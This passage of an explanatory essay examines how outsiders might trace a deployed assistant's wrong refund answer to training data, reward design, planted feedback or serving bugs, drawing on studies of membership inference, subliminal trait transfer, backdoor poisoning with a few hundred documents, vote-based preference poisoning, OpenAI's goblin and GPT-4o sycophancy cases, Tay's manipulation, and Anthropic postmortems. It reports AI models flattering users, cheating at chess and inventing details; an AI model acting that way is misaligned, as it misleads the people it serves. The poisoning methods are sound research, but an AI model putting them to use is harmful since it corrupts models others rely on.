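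Even testers with far more access have had limited success. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion weights to find out how well the strongest kind of test could tell whether a model was trained on a given text. For each text, they compared the model being tested with 128 others, some trained on the text and some not. They measured how often the test gave a higher score to a text the model was trained on than to one it wasn't, so guessing would get 50%. Under realistic training conditions, the test succeeded about 55% to 70% of the time, and the result for the largest model was near the bottom of that range. The test did better when a model had been trained on each text twice. An outsider with black-box access can't train matching models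 for comparison, and Hayes and colleagues report that weaker tests often do no better than guessing.

Some earlier studies reported about 80%, but many of them compared old texts from the model's training data with new ones written after training ended. A test can do well on that comparison by telling old texts from new ones. Comparing the shop's 2021 policy with its 2026 policy would have the same flaw.

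A test's average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a single accusation is correct. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore proposed judging tests by how many training texts they catch while wrongly flagging at most one unseen text in a thousand. Most tests at the time did poorly by this measure. If a hypothetical test flagged 2% of the pages a model saw and 1% of those it didn't, a positive result would double the odds that the model saw a page, raising an investigator's estimate of that probability from 30% to only 46%.

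Outsiders usually cannot measure the false positive rate either. They would need copies of the same model that they knew had never seen the page, which would again require retraining. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests on other kinds of models often flag near neighbours of a training example. They imagine an auditor presenting a positive result to a judge, and the company then showing that the same test also flags similar items it never used. A company could easily use this defence for returns policies, since shops copy them from each other.

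*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) allows three exceptions to the claim in its title. The model may reproduce a long passage, the owner may have watermarked the text, or the owner may have planted a random marker in it before anyone collected it. For example, a shop could pick one of 1,000 random codes and put it on its returns page. If a model later gives that code a higher probability than any of the other 999, the chance of a false accusation is 1 in 1,000. This test requires planning ahead and, usually, access to the model's probabilities.

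It is easier to test whether a whole website was in the training data than to test a single page. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership tests work on language models only when the tester combines the evidence from many documents. But even proof that all the shop's old pages were in the training data would not show that they affected the answer. An OLMo user who finds a document in the collection starts with the same gap in the evidence.

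### A trait that readers cannot see in the data

Anyone who read the harmful text in the examples so far would have recognised it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a reader would not recognise the text responsible. One copy of a model, the teacher, is told to love a certain animal, such as owls, and then writes sequences of numbers. A program removes any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A second copy, the student, trains on the remaining answers without seeing the instruction. After training, the student names the teacher's animal much more often when asked for its favourite.

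In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per student. In one version, a small Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards.

More serious traits can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words, then had it answer 11,000 instructions unrelated to counting or spelling. In the most successful version, a student trained on these answers improved at counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess and the student learned from its number sequences. The student then tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for a model without this training. This student also learned from the probabilities behind the teacher's numbers, so it received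 more information than a reader of the text would see.

The effect generally doesn't occur if the teacher and student come from different original models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this by showing that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal values in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's outputs shifts the student's internal values in the same direction. A different model represents the same concept differently, so the shift doesn't have the same meaning there.

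Blank's and Nief's groups also found the effect only with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It was also sensitive to the system prompt. Nief's wolf figure dropped from 50.4% to 12.9% when students trained with a system prompt were tested without one. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not say how that service trains its models.

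A before-and-after comparison can exaggerate the effect, because fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's preferences even when nobody has planted one. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends comparing each student with one that learned from a teacher with no planted preference. The letter-counting experiment included such a control, whose accuracy stayed at 26.6%.

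Nobody has shown that a habit of promising generous refunds spreads like this. But providers train models on text from earlier models, and reused model outputs were also involved in the goblin case. If the investigator reads every training document and finds nothing about refunds, she still can't rule out the data as the cause unless she knows which model wrote the documents.

### A few hundred documents among billions

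Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tiny share of the training data can have more than a tiny effect on a model. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reports a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

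With 250 documents, the behaviour took hold in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. These documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the behaviour did not take hold. Smaller experiments with other behaviours, some in fine-tuning, also suggested that the number of documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect in the one experiment that tested this.

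The study covers simple behaviours that depend on a special phrase, in models much smaller than today's leading ones. Learning a refund period is different because many pages about other shops compete with the old policy, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply. But the study shows that an investigator can't dismiss a group of documents just because it is a tiny part of the training data. She can't rely on reading a sample either. If 250 harmful documents were hidden among OLMo's 3.2 billion, a random sample of a million would have only about an 8% chance of including any of them.

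### The refund answer at three levels of openness

Suppose first that the shop's assistant runs on a model with open data and open weights. The investigator can search the training data for the shop's name and any mention of returns. If no page mentions the shop, the model did not learn the old policy directly from its training text, though it may have picked up the 90-day figure from other shops. If she finds old copies of the policy, she can remove them all and retrain the model, or at least repeat a late part of training from a saved stage. Some projects publish these stages, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used models with 154 of them to estimate the influence of training examples without retraining.

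If the retrained models output "90 days" 5% of the time on average and comparable models trained with the old pages output it 20% of the time, the risk ratio would be 4. The probability that the pages caused this customer's answer would then be at least 75% under Dawid and Musio's limits, if the difference was clearly larger than the variation between training runs. An outsider could not draw such a conclusion about the original training data at any other level of openness.

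If she has the model's weights but not its training data, she can run the model without the shop's files and calculate the exact probability of "90". She can also fine-tune a copy on the old policy and see whether the wrong answer becomes more common. If it does, she has shown that such a page can produce the error, which is like the first thing the women who sued over Lipitor had to show. She has not shown that the page was in the training data or that it caused the error here. An influence score has the same limitation, because the formula describes what adding a page would do, so she can estimate a score for any page she has, even one the model never saw.

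A black-box investigator can still learn something if the provider sells direct access to the same model, with no search tool attached. She could ask about the shop's returns 200 times, then ask the same question about shops with invented names. If "90 days" came up in 40% of the answers about the real shop and 5% of the others, the model would almost certainly have learned something about this particular shop, probably from its training text. If the rates were equal, she would suspect a general habit, which could come from other shops' pages or from training that rewarded pleasing answers. If she can reach the model only through the shop's own website, this comparison fails, because the harness may add the shop's files to every question.

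## Could an outsider show that feedback or rewards were the cause, or were manipulated?

If the model generates a promise of 90-day returns just as often for invented shops as for the real one, training that rewarded pleasing answers is a more likely cause than the shop's old returns page. To confirm this, an investigator would have to find out what the training rewarded and where the scores came from.

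### From a thumbs-up to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, which may cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company also chooses how much weight each signal gets.

These weights can produce a bad result even if every signal works. Suppose an accuracy score favours "30 days" by 0.2 points, and a score based on customers' votes favours "90 days" by 0.4. If the votes have more than a third of the total weight, training will push the model towards the wrong answer.

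Votes can enter training in several ways. A provider can train a separate reward model to predict what people will like, then use its predictions as scores. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected:

loss = −log σ(β × [r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability before this stage of training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting, set to 1 in this example. At the start both values of r are 0, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The formula does not depend on whether the preferred answer is true. A provider that uses DPO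 has no separate reward model for an investigator to examine.

The wrong refund period could come from a badly designed reward, such as an automatic grader the provider built to encourage warm, accommodating answers. It could also come from honest feedback, if customers gave "90 days" a thumbs-up because they liked it and didn't know it was wrong. Or a reseller who wanted a longer returns period could have voted for it from hundreds of accounts. The provider would need to know which before deciding whether to fix the grader, give votes less weight or exclude the reseller's accounts.

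### Where the goblins came from

In the best-documented case of a badly designed reward, ChatGPT developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) attributes the habit to a reward the company had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality.

OpenAI first counted words and found that after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. It didn't give the starting rates, so "goblin" could have gone from one answer in a million to almost three in a million, or from one in a thousand to almost three in a thousand. ChatGPT has so many users that chance is an unlikely explanation. But users might have started asking about different things, or the new model might have learned from different text, and the count is no evidence that a reward caused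 the rise.

Outsiders could check this part. In March 2026, weeks before OpenAI's explanation, a user called pants2 raised the matter on the forum Hacker News in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*. Arena, a site where people compare models, later used data from its own traffic to chart creature words by GPT version. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes that chart.

OpenAI next found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it. OpenAI points out that a general fashion for goblins on the internet would not produce such a difference. One Hacker News commenter's theory, that models favour words like "gremlins" because they pack a complicated idea into a single word, would not explain it either.

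The Nerdy system prompt is a more serious alternative explanation. It told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness, which might lead it to mention goblins even without a reward, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt explained part of the pattern. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk about fantasy games more than others do. While the personality was available, an outsider could have ruled out that difference between users as the cause by asking the same thousand questions with the personality on and off. OpenAI has since retired the personality, and the published prompt has gaps, so a test today would be only approximate.

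To trace the behavior from the prompt to the reward, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare how each reward signal scored reinforcement learning outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

This is the most important evidence in the post because it concerns the reward itself, but OpenAI didn't say how many datasets there were or how large the difference in scores was. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour of the creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would favour the creatures about 1.3% of the time. With 210 datasets, the same percentage would be almost impossible by chance. If there were only 21, someone who searched through 50 reward signals would have about an even chance of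 finding at least one result this lopsided by luck. That is less of a concern here because the signal that stood out belonged to the personality where the goblins were already concentrated.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" or a playful style that tended to include it. OpenAI could have run a counterfactual test of the reward, without any training, by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in a few hundred outputs and scoring them again. Outsiders have neither the reward nor the outputs, so they have to take this step on trust.

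The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It took this as a sign that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. That is plausible, but the finding does little to distinguish spreading from a shared cause, because another reward or a batch of training text that affected both settings would also produce similar growth in both.

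OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It suggested a loop in which a reward makes the model write about goblins, some of these outputs become training examples, and the next model learns from them. This could explain why GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never offered with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. But OpenAI's post gives no count of the examples and no comparison with how often such words appear in ordinary training text. It also doesn't establish that earlier models wrote those examples.

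### The experiment OpenAI did not report

OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward as a controlled test. It could have continued training two copies of a model from the same point, one with the reward and one without, and then counted mentions of goblins in their answers to ordinary questions. If goblins had become more common only in the first copy's answers, that would have resolved most of the doubts about whether the reward's effect spread to ordinary answers.

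*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a plan for such an experiment, with four training runs that use the same data, number of steps, random seed and hardware and differ only in the reward. One run uses random rewards, to show how much the model would change without useful feedback. The researchers also stored all eight answers the model gave to each prompt, with a separate score for each part of the reward, so that they could trace a suspicious result to the text that had earned it. An investigator who read only the description of the reward would have been wrong about what it did, because the researchers found in a pilot that one part had never received the input it needed and had scored zero throughout, without any error message.

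OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality from the live system in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Based on the earlier figures, they should fall by about two thirds if former Nerdy users start seeing goblins at the same rate as everyone else. But the model had already been trained with the reward, so this fall shows the effect of the personality's prompt, not of the reward. OpenAI then removed the reward and also filtered the creature words out of its training data, so if later models stop mentioning goblins, it will be hard to tell which change worked.

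### What outsiders made of the goblins

Before OpenAI explained why its model kept mentioning goblins, outsiders had found a clue in the company's published code. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the code for OpenAI's Codex tool, which the company had put on GitHub, twice instructed GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. A company would be unlikely to write this if the model never mentioned goblins, so the instruction was good evidence of the habit, but it didn't show the cause.

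The guesses varied. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes one person who thought the cause was heavy training on coding problems, since programmers like to call mysterious bugs cursed. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that a couple of human raters had loved goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their influence.

The post's author spent about an hour testing five GPT versions, asking each one every question ten times. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" most often, 5 times out of 10 for the creature and 8 times out of 10 for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n". The author concluded that the results counted against human feedback as the cause, because a habit learned from feedback should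 have shown up.

A reader soon replied with a link to OpenAI's explanation and thought Alexander had been right. But OpenAI said the cause was a reward for a playful style, and did not mention any raters who loved goblins. The tests were small, and had asked for single words and topics, whereas the habit involved metaphors. If GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in 2% of its answers, ten answers would contain none about 82% of the time. Finding none was therefore almost as likely if a reward had caused the habit as if it hadn't.

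OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction against goblins. Anyone with access can use it to compare GPT-5.5's answers with and without that instruction. The comparison shows how well the instruction works and how strong the habit is without it, but not where the habit came from.

The Nerdy reward probably caused much of the goblin habit. OpenAI named a specific reward, found that it scored creature words higher, and admitted its mistake. The claim that the reward also caused the goblins in GPT-5.5 is weaker, since it depends on the parallel growth and an unspecified number of training examples. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training, although the summary at the top of its post omits this caution.

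### The update that flattered everyone

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an example of feedback that was honest but misleading. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two explanations within days. One of them, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, states without qualification that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model became insincere as a result.

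The second account, on May 2, was longer and much less certain. OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together "may have" caused the problem. It believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had "likely" made the problem worse.

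Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. The second post explains very well how OpenAI builds and tests its updates. But it contains less evidence about the cause than the goblin post, because OpenAI did not report how often the thumbs ratings had favoured flattering answers over better ones, or report a version of the model trained without those ratings. Testing every combination of just the three changes OpenAI named would require eight versions of the model.

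Withdrawing the update tested all its changes together, and even their combined effect was hard for outsiders to isolate. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old model on Monday. Someone who compared answers from Saturday and Wednesday could have been measuring the effects of both the new prompt and the model's restoration.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and relied on the evaluation and trial results. The user trial was based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering people would do well in such a trial, so the good result was not independent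 evidence that the reward was sound.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understands every way it can go wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a logged conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. The praise may have been sincere, but a provider that used it as a reward would teach the model to break those rules again.

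### Were the models already agreeable?

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested whether models that flatter always learned to do so from their ratings. They used 741 saved stages of 30 models, all published by the models' developers. They gave each model a short moral story and inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it. A user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the researchers measured how much more often the model dropped its verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

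Most of the models already had this tendency before the final stages of training, where developers use human preferences. In OLMo-3 7B, disagreement at first raised the chance of dropping the verdict by 24 percentage points. After 2,000 steps on new data that included instructions, it raised the chance by 59 points. The later stages strengthened the tendency in some models and weakened it in others, typically by about 11 points.

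Preference training had a much larger effect on which questions a model gave way on. In the six models where the researchers compared different routes from a shared starting point, they could predict most of the finished model's pattern from the stage just after preference training, but very little of it from the original base model. Two models built on the same base may therefore be about equally agreeable overall but give way on different questions.

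If the shop used such a model, an investigator could ask it "It's 90 days, isn't it?" at every published stage and see when it started to agree. This would narrow the cause to one stage of training without the provider's help, though a stage can include several rewards and a lot of data. OpenAI has not published the stages of GPT-4o. The percentages also come from a test that used moral stories and verdicts the models hadn't reached themselves, so they may not apply to flattery or refunds.

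### Tay and the coordinated attack

Companies have also blamed users for deliberately corrupting a model. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and shut it down about 16 hours later because it was posting racist messages. A spokesperson told eWeek, in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's commenting skills. Peter Lee, who led Microsoft Research, then wrote of a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted a critical oversight. PCWorld noted that he didn't explain how the attack worked, though many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me".

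Tay's conversations were public, so outsiders could partly check why it wrote offensive tweets. Many of them repeated what a user had told Tay to say, and the user's message is enough to explain those. But Tay also wrote offensive things that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Outsiders could not tell whether Tay had learned this from other users that day or from its original training data.

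The tweets also couldn't show whether the attack was coordinated. Dozens of people using the same trick within hours might have planned it together or copied it after seeing it work. Microsoft soon began deleting the worst tweets, so anyone checking its account of the attack needed copies that others had saved. Someone who wants to know whether users manipulated a modern assistant has even less evidence, because the public can't see who gave a thumbs-up to which responses.

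### Can a few voters change a model?

Experiments show that planted feedback can manipulate a model, but how well it works depends a lot on the question. Earlier studies assumed an attacker who could tamper with the training data directly. *PoisonBench* (2024), for example, altered 3% of one public set of preference data and 5% of another. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues simulated an attacker who could only send prompts and vote on the replies, as an ordinary user can.

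Researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 rated answers, of which 10% came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset. The attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real. Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. With fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a dashboard that tracked such scores would not have revealed the attack.

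The number of planted votes mattered more than their share, much as with the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. With 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the planted votes all push the model in one direction, and that the ordinary votes, which concern other subjects, don't counteract them.

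The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model still wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the fake news, even when the attacker supplied 40% of the training data. In a larger preliminary test, with 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Under DPO, the planted claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-form ones. The researchers call these results comparable to their main ones, which seems to overstate them. They also tested only small models, and commercial providers may have safeguards that the experiments lacked. An attacker who wanted the assistant to tell customers they have 90 days to return a coat might therefore need a very large number of votes.

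A provider could find planted feedback and still be wrong to blame it for the output. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers planted 10% of the preference pairs to make two models criticise AI without being asked. Both models learned to prefer the planted answer in nearly all of those pairs, but when answering new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time in one model and 7% in the other.

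### Telling manipulation from a faulty reward

Suppose 500 honest customers vote on the correct answer, "30 days", and 300 like it, while another 500 vote on "90 days" and 250 like it. The correct answer leads by 60% to 50%. If a reseller then adds 200 thumbs-ups for "90 days", its approval rises to 64% and it takes the lead. An investigator needs the individual votes, because she can't tell from the two totals whether someone added votes or customers really preferred the longer period.

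| Evidence | Someone manipulated the votes | Honest votes misled | The reward was badly designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who voted | Linked accounts, perhaps opened together | Many unrelated customers | Votes may play no part |
| When the scores shifted | Often in a burst | Usually gradually | When the provider changed the reward |
| What the reward model favours | One particular claim | Pleasing answers on many subjects | Whatever the design encourages, including side effects |
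| Removing the suspect votes and retraining | The error becomes much rarer | Little change | Little change |

No single row is enough to show manipulation. A burst of votes might follow a sale that brought in many customers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that annotators differ in systematic ways and that some answers are hard to judge, so honest raters can also look coordinated. If a contractor tells its raters to favour friendly replies, they may all make the same mistake at the same time without anyone intending harm.

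Testing the reward model can help if the investigator knows which answers to compare. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that ordinary evaluation scores did not easily reveal tampering with a reward model. But a tampered model behaved very differently from a clean one when comparing the planted answers with the ones that raters had originally preferred. In the refund case, an investigator could use the reward model to score the same polite reply with "30 days" and with "90 days", then repeat this for delivery times and discounts. If it favoured the more generous number only for refunds, she would have a reason to check who had voted on those answers.

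The provider has nearly everything she would need for this, including the account details, the times of the votes, the raters' instructions and the reward model. The shop may have votes from its own website, and the customer knows only how she voted. Outsiders might find a forum where people organised the voting. This would show that someone tried to manipulate the assistant, but not that the provider trained on those votes or that they changed the assistant's answers. A provider that blames an attack could retrain the reward model without the suspect votes and report how its scores for the two refund periods changed.

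## Could an outsider detect a fault in how the model was run?

A fault in the serving stack is easier for outsiders to detect than a bad reward or an old page in the training data, because it usually begins on a particular day and may affect only some machines. An outsider can send the same questions before and after that day, or to two companies that run the same model, and compare the answers. If the weights are public, they can also compare those answers with ones from their own copy.

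### Three bugs in one month

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. In one, starting on August 5, Anthropic accidentally sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers it was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. The postmortem doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers. They received about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

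About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a rare fault can affect that many people if they send a lot of messages. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got much worse answers than others, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

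On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. The answer to a question in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The remaining bug affected the sampler. A large model's probabilities are spread over many chips, and the software has to find the most probable tokens before it draws one. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. Parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently and so ranked different tokens first, and the engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26), they fixed the rounding and removed the workaround. It had also been masking a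 deeper bug, in which a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

In the refund example, such a bug could remove "30", the more probable answer, and leave only "90". Every customer whose request triggered the bug would get the answer "90 days", even though nothing was wrong with the model's weights.

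Anthropic confirmed the sampling bug in its Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, although it never reproduced the bug there.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't see the answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. The bugs also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company didn't immediately connect them with the routing change it had made that day. It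 has since switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

An outsider could have compared Claude across providers to learn something that the complaints did not reveal. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude. Misrouted requests on Amazon's service peaked at 0.18%, and the TPU setting and the sampling bug affected neither company's service. Someone who sent enough identical prompts to Anthropic and Amazon in the last days of August could have found a difference between their outputs. If both were running the same weights, that difference would have pointed to the serving stack.

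### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes faults in the harness and its settings. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which influences how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had found only slightly worse results at medium effort, but users complained, and the company restored the higher default on April 7.

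The second change was meant to save time and money. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, including why it made its previous edits. The servers keep a temporary copy of this text, which makes the next request cheaper, and delete it after a period of inactivity. On March 26, Anthropic therefore started removing old reasoning when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. The program should have done this once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic thinks the repeated loss of the temporary copies also explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

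The bug got past human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10. The company called long-idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) counted 11 of his own and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions.

On April 16, after several weeks of testing had found no harm, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. During the investigation, engineers removed parts of the prompt to measure their effect, as xAI said it had done with Grok's. They used a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on April 20. The 3% drop is the best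 evidence of a cause in the postmortem, although Anthropic didn't name the evaluation or say how many tasks it included.

Anthropic promised to have more of its employees use the public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and introduce risky changes gradually. Unlike the 2025 account, this one does not give the share of users or requests that each fault affected.

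### What users found in their own logs

Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer, so its users had much more evidence than the refund customer has. In April, before the postmortem came out, a long analysis on GitHub called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks". It appeared to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). The analysis covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

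The same figures appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an analysis that benvanik (2026) posted with a note that Claude had produced it. Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited from January 30 to February 12, and 2.0 from March 8 to March 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

These counts are good evidence that Claude was working differently, but weaker evidence that Claude itself had changed. The 6.2% represents 72 edits, so the early period had only about 1,200 edits in total, compared with about 15,000 in the later one. The workload had also grown, from one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and more than ten, across ten projects, in March. A longer baseline would have helped, but the user reported that Claude had deleted the January logs.

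The counts from a script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" are very weak evidence of a change. The script fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but the user had written it in response to such phrases, so it probably wasn't running in the earlier period.

The analysis linked the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning text from users. The share of reasoning blocks that were hidden rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 100% by March 12, and complaints grew in the same week. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that this change affected only the display. The timing supports him, because the analysis estimated from a signature attached to each block that reasoning had already become about 67% shorter by late February, before Anthropic hid any of it. The lower effort setting also arrived one day before the hiding began, so the effects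 of the two changes are hard to separate in a user's log. Claude Code had a switch for each, so users could have tested them one at a time.

The analysis also suggested that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy, and Nolan reports widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power. The logs provide little evidence of such rationing. After March 8, the estimated reasoning was 17.7% shorter in off-peak hours than in working hours, whereas users who blamed busy servers had expected it to be longer. The estimate for 1 a.m., the best hour of the day, came from only 13 blocks. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. Session logs can't show whether that is true, because they don't record the company's reasons.

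Users were right that Claude Code had become worse and that the model was often thinking less. Some felt "gaslit" by the company's response (Fortune, 2026). Users may also have been right about something missing from the postmortem, because all three of its causes began on or after March 4, but the number of files Claude read per edit had already fallen sharply by mid-February. Cherny mentioned another change in his reply, "adaptive thinking", which arrived with Opus 4.6 on February 9 and lets the model decide how long to think.

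In a second comment, bcherny discussed five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all requested high effort. The model had invented details, such as a software version, in turns with no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. He wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to allocate too little reasoning to some turns and that his team was investigating, and he suggested turning the feature off. One commenter reported a huge improvement after turning it off, but another was still getting poor results.

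Only Anthropic could compare thousands of users with different settings or, once the reasoning text was hidden, see how much the model had reasoned in each turn. But a user could in principle have found the idle-session bug by recording the program's outgoing requests, because each faulty request included an instruction to Anthropic's servers to keep only the latest block of reasoning. The analysis did use this kind of recorder, but to look for reasoning in the replies, and its data stopped on April 1, six days after the bug appeared.

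### How many prompts does it take?

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a change like the length instruction made a model worse. She has a set of tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, and she thinks the pass rate may have fallen from 80% to 77%. She needs enough tasks to tell a real fall from chance. Statisticians call the probability of detecting a real difference the power of a test, and they often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of prompts needed in each group is about

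n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 80% and 77%, the formula gives

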